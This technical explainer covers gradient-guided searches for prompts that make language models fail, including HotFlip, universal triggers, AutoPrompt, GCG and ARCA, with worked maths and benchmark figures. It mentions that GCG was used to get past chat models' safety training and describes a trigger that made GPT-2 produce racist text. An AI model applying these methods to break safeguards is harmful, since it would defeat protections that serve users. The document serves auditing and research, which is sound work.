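# Gradient-guided search for prompts that make a language model fail: from HotFlip to ARCA

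## Why search for the prompts that make a language model fail

Gradient-guided prompt search is a method of testing language models. A search program starts from a random string of words, calculates which changes of wording would push the model towards some unwanted behaviour, and tries the most promising ones. It repeats this until the behaviour appears or time runs out. Developers can use the method to audit a model for failures before release. People who want to break a model's safeguards can also use it, and much of the later work on the method comes from them.

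*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) reports a harmless case. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". The prompt is roughly French but the continuation is English, so it would be of little use to a French speaker.

An auditor who typed French sentences into GPT-2 and read the replies might find other switches of language, but probably not this one, because nobody would think of typing that string. It isn't really a sentence, and Jones and colleagues concede that some of their French prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces. They found it by writing down a score that is high when the prompt looks French and the output looks English. A program called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) then changed both texts piece by piece until it had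 a prompt and an output that GPT-2 really produces from it.

### What a language model computes

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or character that the model reads or writes as one unit, and the vocabulary is the set of all tokens. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while rarer strings are split into several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Many tokens include the space before a word and others don't, so the odd "versdu" in the French prompt probably came from the search putting a token without a leading space right after another token.

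A computer stores each token as a number, its position in the vocabulary. In course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number can also be written as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. For GPT-2, the vector has a single 1 and 50,256 zeros. The model also contains a table with one row per token, and multiplying the one-hot vector by this table gives the token's row. This row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the token. In the version of GPT-2 that produced the French example, each embedding is 1,280 numbers long.

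From the embeddings of everything so far, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is in place the model calculates afresh, and now "the" has 0.77. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole output is the product of these steps, so "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, and programs usually add logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an output o made of the tokens o₁ to oₙ:

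log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + … + log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, "all the" comes to −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at every step, here "all" and then "the", so each prompt has exactly one completion. If a program instead draws each token at random according to its probability, one prompt can get many different replies. Greedy decoding suits an auditor because a prompt either makes the model fail or doesn't, and anyone with the same model can check. But it doesn't always produce the most probable output overall. If no token after "all" had exceeded a probability of 0.5, the most probable output beginning with "all" would have had a probability of at most 0.22, and one beginning with "the" could have reached 0.33.

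The last ingredient is the gradient, a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which a calculation's result changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. For a² + 3b at a = 2 and b = 1, the gradient is (4, 3), so raising a by 0.01 raises the result by about 0.04. Training a model uses gradients with respect to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A prompt search keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take the gradient at the prompt's one-hot vectors and use it to roughly predict the effect of putting a different token at a given position.

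Gradient-guided search requires white-box access, which means being able to run the model's weights and compute gradients. A developer has this access to its own models, and anyone can have it to a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who uses a model through a website can only read its replies.

### How many prompts there are

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible eight-token prompts. Testing a million of them every second would take around 10²⁴ years, compared with about four years for all three-token prompts. Nearly all of the eight-token prompts are gibberish, and an auditor may well care only about the sensible ones, but those are also far too many to list.

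An auditor can make the search smaller by improving an eight-token prompt one token at a time, keeping seven tokens fixed, trying every token in the vocabulary at the remaining position and choosing the best. Each try still needs its own run of the model, so one position takes 50,257 runs and one pass over the whole prompt takes about 400,000. Jones and colleagues let their searches make up to 50 passes. Fifty brute-force passes over an eight-token prompt would take some 20 million runs for one attempt from one starting point, and the attempt might still fail. The gradient gives an estimate for all 50,257 candidates at once, so the model only has to run on the few that look best.

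### Why random testing misses failures that users will meet

An auditor could also skip the search, draw a sample of realistic prompts and see what goes wrong. This works well for common failures and needs no mathematics. But the sample can miss a rare failure that someone is still likely to encounter when the model has many users.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to Adam Fry of OpenAI in an interview summarised in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. At one billion queries a day, the same failure would happen about 1,000 times daily.

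The arithmetic here is just the number of queries times the probability of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the same formula and calls it a first-order approximation, since it treats queries as independent and leaves out users who adapt to what they see. For the worst failures, the auditor may care more about the chance that it happens even once. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the failure, that chance is

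1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is one in a million, the probability of at least one failure is 63% after a million queries and above 99.99% after ten million. Whether this matters depends on the failure. A thousand English replies to French prompts are a nuisance, but in settings such as medical infrastructure, a single failure can be unacceptable, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

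Random sampling works badly at these rates, as Wu and Hilton's set-up shows. They took small language models of one, two and four layers and chose target tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To measure the true rates, they had to run more than four billion inputs for each model and type of input. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. With that many runs, random sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits for the most common of these outputs and 0.00007 for the rarest, so only about one test in 15,000 would catch the rarest. The other tests would find no hits, and a result of zero gives no way to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

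The failure rate also depends on the mix of prompts, which changes after release. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common when people choose them on purpose. A user who is looking for the failure doesn't sample prompts at random, and once that user posts a working prompt online, other people can copy it.

Statistical forecasting partly addresses this problem. The 2025 forecasting paper, which has the same first author as the ARCA paper, Erik Jones, estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour when the model answers it many times, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they assume that the test queries come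 from the same mix as the later ones, and they don't identify the prompts that would cause failures in the larger deployment. A search finds an actual prompt that makes the model fail, but it doesn't estimate how often users will enter that prompt or others like it.

### Why before release

In the ARCA paper, Jones and colleagues give several reasons to audit a model before release instead of relying on a filter that scores each reply and blocks the bad ones. The filter also blocks harmless replies that score badly, and these mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. A model that steers a robot or a car cannot just withhold its next instruction in the middle of a movement. Scoring every reply slows the service down, whereas the computation for an audit is done before release.

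Their most interesting reason is that an audit can work with an imperfect score. A filter lets through every bad reply that the score fails to recognise. In an audit, the score has to recognise only some instances of a failure, because those are enough to alert the developer to the whole class. The argument holds only if the developer can then repair the whole class, which is far from certain. The most common remedy is to train the model further on the failures that a search has found, but Wu and Hilton note that such training generally carries over only weakly to failures that a different search method would find. The case for auditing first is strong, but it doesn't make filters redundant, and a developer can use both.

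### Where test prompts come from

When random sampling is no longer enough, an auditor can get prompts from several other sources. People can write them by hand, which is still a strong method but takes a lot of labour. Templates, which are sentences with slots to fill in, produce prompts in bulk, but someone has to write new templates for each new behaviour. Prompts scraped from existing text are natural but cover only what people have already written. Another language model, with or without special training, can write prompts that are usually fluent. However, according to *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), this approach is limited to prompts the model would itself generate, and training a model for the job takes a lot of computing power.

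Direct search looks through all kinds of token sequences, including ones nobody would write. It needs no training, and the auditor can target a new behaviour by writing a new score. But the auditor usually needs white-box access and has to accept nonsensical prompts like "faire affluent lieu versdu".

The gradient-guided branch of direct search goes back to 2018, when Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, a method for altering a text so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for universal triggers, token sequences that each produce a behaviour when added to many different inputs. In 2020 Taylor Shin and colleagues introduced AutoPrompt to extract factual knowledge from models. ARCA and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) both appeared in 2023. Andy Zou and colleagues made GCG by modifying AutoPrompt, and used it to get past the safety training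 of chat models. Many variants of GCG followed, but they were tested under different conditions, which made it hard to tell which worked best. In 2026 Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 prompt optimisers, not all of them gradient-based, giving each the same amount of compute.

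## Estimating the effect of a token swap from one gradient

HotFlip, AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA all start from the same estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced it in *HotFlip* (2017) to mislead text classifiers. In one example, their classifier put a news item about the South African township of Soweto in the World category with 57% confidence. After they changed "mood" to "mooP", it put the item in Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

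A program could find such a change by trying every character at every position and running the classifier each time. HotFlip instead runs the classifier once forwards, to get the result, and once backwards, to get the gradient. It uses that gradient to estimate the effect of every possible change. The tokens in the main experiments were single characters, but the same mathematics applies to the larger tokens of a language model.

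### Deriving the estimate

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at a task. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for changes that raise the loss, because they wanted the classifier to be wrong. An auditor looking for a particular failure can instead define a loss that is low when that failure occurs, and use the same formula to look for changes that lower it.

Suppose that token a stands at some position, and the auditor wants to know what would happen with token b there instead. To turn the one-hot vector x for a into the one for b, subtract 1 at a and add 1 at b. The swap is therefore a vector too, with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each slope in the gradient by the change in its entry of x and adding up the results gives the linear estimate:

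predicted change in L = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The second term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the first term is enough to rank them. Comparing candidates at different positions requires both terms.

No text contains 99% of one token and 1% of another, but the model can still process a vector with 0.99 at a and 0.01 at b, which produces a blend of the two embeddings. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input starts to move from a toward b. The linear estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at that rate all the way to b.

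In practice, programs often work with embeddings. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that looking up a token's row in the embedding table has no gradient, whereas the equivalent multiplication by the one-hot vector does. Call the table E, the rows for the two tokens e_a and e_b, and the gradient of the loss at the current embedding g. By the chain rule, the slope for any token is the dot product of its row with g, so ∂L/∂x_b = e_b · g, and the estimate becomes

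predicted change in L = (e_b − e_a) · g

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same expression to choose words that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy. Multiplying the whole table by g gives the slopes for every token in the vocabulary at once. For the version of GPT-2 that produced the French example, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,280 numbers, so this takes about 64 million multiplications for each position. GPT-2 does a multiplication of the same size each time it turns its internal state into next-token scores, so this step takes little compute.

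Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, count a backward pass as taking twice as long as a forward pass. By that count, estimating the effect of every possible token at each position of an eight-token prompt would take about as long as three forward passes, while brute force needs about 400,000.

### A case where the best-ranked swap does harm

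A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Let each embedding have only two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and let the loss be

L(e) = 0.5e₁ − e₂ + 2e₂²

The auditor wants to lower it. The current token is a = (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The slopes are 0.5 for e₁ and −1 + 4e₂ for e₂, so at a the gradient is g = (0.5, −1). There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | True change |
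|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0, 1) | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| c | (2, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| d | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.45 | −0.37 |

For b, the difference from a is (−1, 1), and its dot product with g is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. This makes b look by far the best choice, but the true loss at b is 1.0, twice the loss at a.

At a fraction t of the way from a to b, the loss is 0.5 − 1.5t + 2t². It falls at first, as the gradient predicts, to a minimum of about 0.22 at t = 0.375. It then rises, passing its starting value at t = 0.75 and reaching 1.0 at b. The minimum lies at a blend of a and b that matches no token, and the full swap overshoots it.

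The error comes from the curvature of the loss, which the gradient leaves out. For a swap with difference Δ = e_b − e_a, the largest part of the error is usually ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy case this is the whole error, and it equals 2 times the square of the change in e₂, which is 2 for b and 0.08 for d. The estimate for c is exact, even though c is further from a than d is, because the loss is linear in that direction.

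The remedy is to use the ranking as a shortlist. If the program runs the model on the two candidates with the lowest predictions, b and d, it finds that b makes things worse and picks d. Running the model on the shortlisted candidates is called exact rescoring. With only b on the shortlist, the program would have to accept a worse prompt or make no change.

### Insertions, deletions and several changes in a row

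HotFlip can also insert or delete a character by treating the operation as a series of flips, each of which swaps one character for another. To turn "cat" into "cart", it flips the third character from t to r and then flips the empty space after the word to t. To turn "cart" back into "cat", it flips r to t and the final t to an empty space. The estimated effect of an insertion or deletion is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

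Long chains would then have an unfair advantage because their estimates add up more terms. Each flip puts one −1 and one +1 into the vector, so a chain of N flips has length √(2N), which is about 1.41 for a single flip and 2 for the two-flip insertion in "cat". Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by this length, which gives a predicted change in the loss per unit of distance. An insertion in their classifier's input shifts only the rest of one word, but an insertion in a language model's prompt would shift every later token, and an estimate built from that many simultaneous changes would be much less reliable.

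One change is often not enough to mislead a classifier, and two changes that each help on their own may cancel out when combined. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts, extends each by one more change, and again keeps the best. It calculates a new gradient after every change. To score a sequence of changes, it adds up the estimates for the individual changes, each calculated on the text with all earlier changes made.

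If b is now the number of texts in the beam and r the number of changes, the search needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Exactly testing every change to a text of L characters with an alphabet of |V| would need O(brL|V|) forward passes. With a beam of 10, 20 changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 96, the search needs about 200 passes in each direction, compared with 3.84 million forward passes for exact testing. HotFlip achieves this saving by relying on the estimates and skipping the rescoring that would have caught the bad swap in the toy case.

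### What HotFlip did to the classifiers of its day

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four categories. The classifier was a small network that read text character by character. HotFlip could change up to 10% of an item's characters, and only where the result wasn't another word in the vocabulary, so that a change would look like a typo and not alter the meaning.

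With a beam of 10, the search misled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even counting only mistakes made with at least 0.9 confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Around 80% of the changes were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. A search that kept only the best text at each step did worse, particularly when high confidence was required. Random character changes also did worse.

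People could still read the altered items. Crowd workers classified 600 items, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean ones and 85.71% on the altered ones. The classifier had classified all 600 correctly before the changes but misclassified all 300 altered items.

The speed of the estimate also made it practical to produce altered texts during training and teach the classifier to handle them. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, adding noise to the embeddings and adding random character changes:

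| Training | Errors on clean text | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's changes worked best on both measures, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time during training, they calculated one gradient and made all the highest-ranked flips at once, while the test attack used the full beam search. The classifier was trained against a weaker attack, and this training only partly carried over to the stronger one, much as Wu and Hilton warn.

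HotFlip did much worse with whole words. An altered film review only counts as a failure if it still means the same, since replacing "good" with "bad" should change the classifier's answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). They also ruled out replacing very common words, such as "the", and swapping a word for another form of itself. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's answer for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had got right. In one scathing review, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the answer.

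The number is low because the rules were strict, so it is little guide to the quality of the estimate. An auditor looking for prompts like "faire affluent lieu versdu" doesn't need to preserve meaning and can drop such rules. But then any token in the vocabulary can be swapped in, and the estimate is less reliable over that wider range.

### Tokens lie far apart

*TaylorGAN* (2020), a method for training text generators, uses the same kind of estimate and already warned that its error grows with the distance between embeddings. For tokens, that distance is rarely small. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the minimum allowed in HotFlip's word experiments, are 63% of that length apart, and two at right angles are 141% of it apart.

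Ranking candidates by their predicted change makes this worse. Along any one direction, the predicted change grows in proportion to the distance from the current token's embedding, while the error from curvature grows with the square of that distance. The top candidates tend to rank highly partly because they are far away, which also makes their predictions the least reliable. A method can therefore have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the top candidates.

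Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) seem to have encountered this problem in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*. They used a version of GCG to find pairs of tokens whose internal representations had a chosen degree of similarity. This worked for the last layer of their models, but in earlier layers the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. They suspected that the steps were too large, so they excluded tokens with gradients beyond a certain limit, rejected any swap that didn't lower the loss enough, and tightened the limit after each rejection. In the toy case, a limit of −1 on the predicted change would likewise have removed b and left d.

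Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used a gradient taken at one set of worked examples in a prompt to estimate what the model would output if the whole set were replaced. Their reported errors are mostly below 1% for models of up to 34 billion parameters, but these are squared relative errors, so 1% corresponds to a typical error of about 10%. The error also grew as the sets became less similar. For DeepSeek-7B, it rose from 0.21% when the embeddings differed by 15–20% to 1.40% when they differed by 35–40%, or from roughly 5% to 12% without the squaring. These are still good estimates, but they come from randomly chosen sets of sensible examples, whereas a prompt search picks out the most extreme predictions from tens of thousands of tokens.

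*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) found similar accuracy for a different kind of change. The experiment scaled down the internal state of one token at one layer, then compared the resulting drop in the log-probability of the model's answer with the drop predicted by the gradient. Across eight solutions to maths problems, the two agreed to within about 10% at the median. The experiment didn't replace any tokens, so it mainly shows that gradients inside a language model can be informative about fairly large changes, at least when those changes only scale down an existing state.

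### GlitchMiner's answer: search nearby

If distance causes the errors, a program can consider only close neighbours. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this to look for glitch tokens, which a model can't process normally, often because they rarely appeared in its training data. A simple test is to ask the model to repeat the token. If it's a glitch token, the model may produce a different word or nonsense.

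GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain about what to write when it should repeat them. Its measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction:

H(t) = −Σ P(v | t) log P(v | t)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P(v | t) is the probability that the model outputs v when prompted to repeat t. The entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when it is spread over many tokens.

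The search starts from the token with the shortest embedding, since earlier work had found that such tokens are often faulty. At each step, it calculates the entropy and its gradient at the current token, t₀, and finds the 32 nearest tokens it hasn't checked. It estimates the entropy of each one linearly as H(t₀) + (e_t − e_t₀) · g, where g is now the gradient of the entropy. It then runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded requests.

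Wu and colleagues tried this on ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it checked. Magikarp, which looks for unusual embeddings, found 554, and GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings, found 41. After 2,000 tokens the averages were 980, 886 and 93. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Magikarp had found more than GlitchMiner after 1,000 tokens (664 against 568), but GlitchMiner had found more by 2,000.

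The tests most relevant to the linear estimate varied the size of the neighbourhood. Detection generally fell as the neighbourhood grew, and fell sharply when the search could choose from the whole vocabulary. Wu and colleagues conclude that the estimate becomes less accurate with distance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure its error directly, and the drop in detection could have another cause. GlitchHunter's design is based on the observation that glitch tokens cluster together. If they do, a search that stays close to one glitch token will find others even with a poor estimate.

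They also describe AutoPrompt's embedding gradients as an improvement on HotFlip's one-hot gradients. The gradients can't be an improvement if the two methods are otherwise the same, because (e_b − e_a) · g equals the one-hot estimate. AutoPrompt's advantage has to come from testing several candidates in each round, which Wu and colleagues also mention.

Considering only tokens close to the current one suits a search for single faulty tokens, which will eventually check a large part of the vocabulary anyway. It suits a search for prompts less well, because the useful token may have nothing in common with the current one. HotFlip's 41 examples suggest that there may be few useful swaps among close neighbours, although its other rules also kept that number down. ARCA considers the whole vocabulary and averages the gradients at several random tokens, so its estimate depends less on the current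 token.

### How often the ranking is right

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking for dense retrievers, models that turn search queries and passages into vectors in order to match them. The gradient's first choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size in one of the paper's examples, would be the best swap about 0.003% of the time.

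Cardoso and colleagues ran a more recent test on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, searching for prompts that strongly activate a latent. A latent is a direction in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable pattern, such as text about magnets. They drew swaps at random from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, as GCG does, and recorded which ones increased the activation. Swaps near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than swaps near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because the rare large gains tended to be near the top.

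They also tested tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, and there the better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. The gradient is therefore more useful for choosing a shortlist of tokens than for ordering the tokens within it. However, when the candidates came from Gemma's own next-token predictions, many of the helpful ones had middling or very poor gradient ranks. The helpful tokens with the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which a search that relies only on the gradient would rarely try.

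Exact rescoring can correct a bad order within the shortlist, but it can't recover a token missing from it. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) includes an early test of how much rescoring helps. It compares attacks on a classifier of rude comments using HotFlip and HotFlip+, which uses gradients to narrow down the flips and then runs the classifier on many of those that remain. HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed 4.5 flips on average to change the classifier's answer, while HotFlip+ needed 3.2 with a beam of only 3. But each flip took about four times as long, and a whole attack nearly three times as long. The extra time may be worth it for an attacker who wants to change as few characters as possible, but an auditor who only wants to find a failure may prefer the faster search.

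Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for language models in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose up to 30% of the token positions at random, and replaced the tokens there to make the text as improbable as possible for the model. At each position they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model with each one in place, and kept the one that made the text least probable, or the original token if none lowered the probability. For comparison, they put random tokens at the same positions.

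For the smallest GPT-2, the average loss per token was 3.92 on the original text, 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with the rescored swaps. The rescored swaps also raised the loss more than random ones on the three larger GPT-2 models and on two Qwen2.5 models. The gap was smaller for Qwen. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the loss was 9.80 with rescored swaps and 8.61 with random ones. Random tokens also raise the loss a lot at this swap rate, so the gradient accounts for only part of the increase.

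Chan and colleagues then varied the length of the shortlist on the smallest GPT-2. With only the token the gradient ranked first at each position, the loss was 8.91, barely above the result for random tokens. This comparison slightly understates the gradient's usefulness, because the program kept the original token whenever the top-ranked one failed, whereas it always inserted the random replacements. Even so, most of the benefit came from running the model on more candidates. Going from one candidate to five added about 0.9 to the loss. Going from 50 to 100 added another 0.6 and brought it to 11.65, but doubled the number of model runs for every position.

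## Turning the swap estimate into a prompt search

A prompt search takes a gradient, shortlists some swaps, runs the model on them and keeps the best, then repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Most of these searches are forms of coordinate ascent, which improves one position of the prompt at a time while the others stay fixed. The methods that followed HotFlip differ mainly in which positions they consider, how many tokens they shortlist, how many swaps they test by running the model and how many unfinished prompts they keep. They also differ in whether the final prompt has to work on one input or on many.

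### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip alters one text at a time, and a change that misleads a classifier on one news item may do nothing to the next. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, short token sequences that produce the same mistake when added to any input. If f(t; x) is the model's output for trigger t followed by input x, and y is the wrong answer they want, the search tries to minimise

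the average over inputs x of L(y, f(t; x))

The linear estimate suits this task because averaging the estimates for many inputs is the same as averaging their gradients first. For a batch of m inputs with gradients g₁ to g_m at the same trigger position,

predicted average change = (e_b − e_a) · (g₁ + … + g_m)/m

The program needs a gradient from every input but ranks the vocabulary only once. The average can hide differences between inputs. If a swap lowers the loss by 0.5 on six reviews and raises it by 0.3 on the other four, the average change is −0.18, so the swap looks good even though it makes the trigger worse on 40% of the batch.

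The search starts from filler such as "the the the" and works through the trigger from left to right. At each position it shortlists k tokens, runs the model on the batch with each one in place, and keeps the triggers with the lowest loss. For sentiment classifiers, Wallace and colleagues shortlisted 20 tokens and kept one trigger. For models that answer questions about a paragraph, they shortlisted 20 tokens and kept the five best triggers, so they tested about 100 candidates at each position. For GPT-2, they shortlisted 100 tokens and kept one trigger.

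Their best-known result comes from a small classifier of film reviews. Putting the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. The search excluded a list of sentiment words, since "awful" would have been a trivial answer. The final test used different reviews from the search, so the trigger's effect wasn't limited to the reviews used to find it.

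SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two SNLI models and searched for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced accuracy on pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis from about 89% to 0.03% for one model and 0.15% for the other. For a third model, which the search had never used, accuracy fell from 91% to 0.5%.

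"Nobody" is a negative word, so a reader might think that the models had simply understood it. But the cause seems to lie in the training data. Wallace and colleagues scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Of all the words in SNLI hypotheses, "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and used high-PMI words directly as triggers. Adding "tv", which is not a negation, cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pairs to 1.45%. The models had learned which words tend to go with which label, and adding one such word could change a prediction even though the rest of both sentences stayed the same.

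Other researchers had found these correlations in SNLI by 2018, so the search confirmed a known bias. But it required no prior knowledge of that bias, which is encouraging for an auditor. The search was much less successful on contradictory pairs, where the best words cut accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict implication when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair. A universal trigger reveals only the weaknesses that the same few tokens can exploit on most inputs.

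They also found a six-token trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. A GPT-2 model three times as large did so in 58 of 100, although the search had never run on it. In this case, they got similar results when they left the user's text out of the search, which reduced the computation in each step.

### Testing candidates on fresh examples

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search to find out what facts a model has learned. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. To ask which position an athlete plays, a person might write "[name] plays in [blank] position". AutoPrompt keeps the name and the blank but searches for the words between them, using the same words for all athletes. For this question, it found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive".

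At each step, AutoPrompt picks one trigger position and shortlists the k tokens with the highest estimated gain in the probability of the right answers. It then runs the model with each token in that position and keeps the best. Each step requires k forward passes in addition to the gradient computation.

AutoPrompt calculates the gradient on one batch of examples but tests the candidates on another. A few odd examples in the first batch can make a token look good, and testing it on the same batch would repeat the error. After each round, AutoPrompt scores the current prompt on a third set, and at the end it returns the highest-scoring prompt, even if that isn't the last one. An auditor who wants a prompt that works beyond the search examples needs to split the data in a similar way.

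Shin and colleagues tested BERT on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces and native languages, using up to 1,000 known facts of each kind for the search. They compared AutoPrompt with hand-written prompts and with prompts that other researchers had collected by mining and paraphrasing text. The figures show how often BERT's first answer was right, on an established test called LAMA and on a second test set from the same source as most of the search examples:

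| Prompts | LAMA | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Mined or paraphrased (best single prompt) | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| AutoPrompt, 7 tokens | 43.3% | 45.6% |

The advantage was largest for facts that are hard to ask about in a short phrase. For people's professions, accuracy was 0.6% with the hand-written prompt and 14.7% with AutoPrompt. Hand-written prompts were competitive where an ordinary phrase such as "was born in" expresses the fact. For the instruments that musicians play, the mined prompts did better than AutoPrompt, with 18.0% against 15.4%.

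Shin and colleagues conclude that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested, and that any prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. But part of AutoPrompt's gain over hand-written prompts may come from favouring common answers. The researchers report that when some answers are much more common than others in the search examples, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. They kept the answers out of the prompts, but a prompt can favour "politician" without containing the word. AutoPrompt also led the hand-written prompts by 19 points on the second test set, against 12 on LAMA. Favouring common answers would produce this pattern, because the answers in the second set are distributed more like those in the search examples.

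Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a high score can be misleading. They gave BERT a sentence containing the fact and searched for prompts that would make it extract the answer. BERT was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a model trained to extract such facts. They then put false facts into the sentences and searched again. BERT dropped to 56.4% while the trained model scored 58.8%, which shows that many of BERT's earlier correct answers had come from facts it had memorized rather than from the sentences.

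### Choosing the position by testing several

AutoPrompt picks a position before testing whether any swap there will help, whereas GCG tests swaps at different positions before choosing one. GCG takes the gradient at every position, shortlists k tokens for each, and draws B candidate prompts at random, each with one token swapped. It then runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

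GCG's original settings, which Ben-Tov and Sharif reproduce, are a prompt of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, so GCG tests about a tenth of them at each step. Over 500 steps it tests 256,000 swaps. With GPT-2's vocabulary, testing every possible swap in the same prompt once would take about a million runs.

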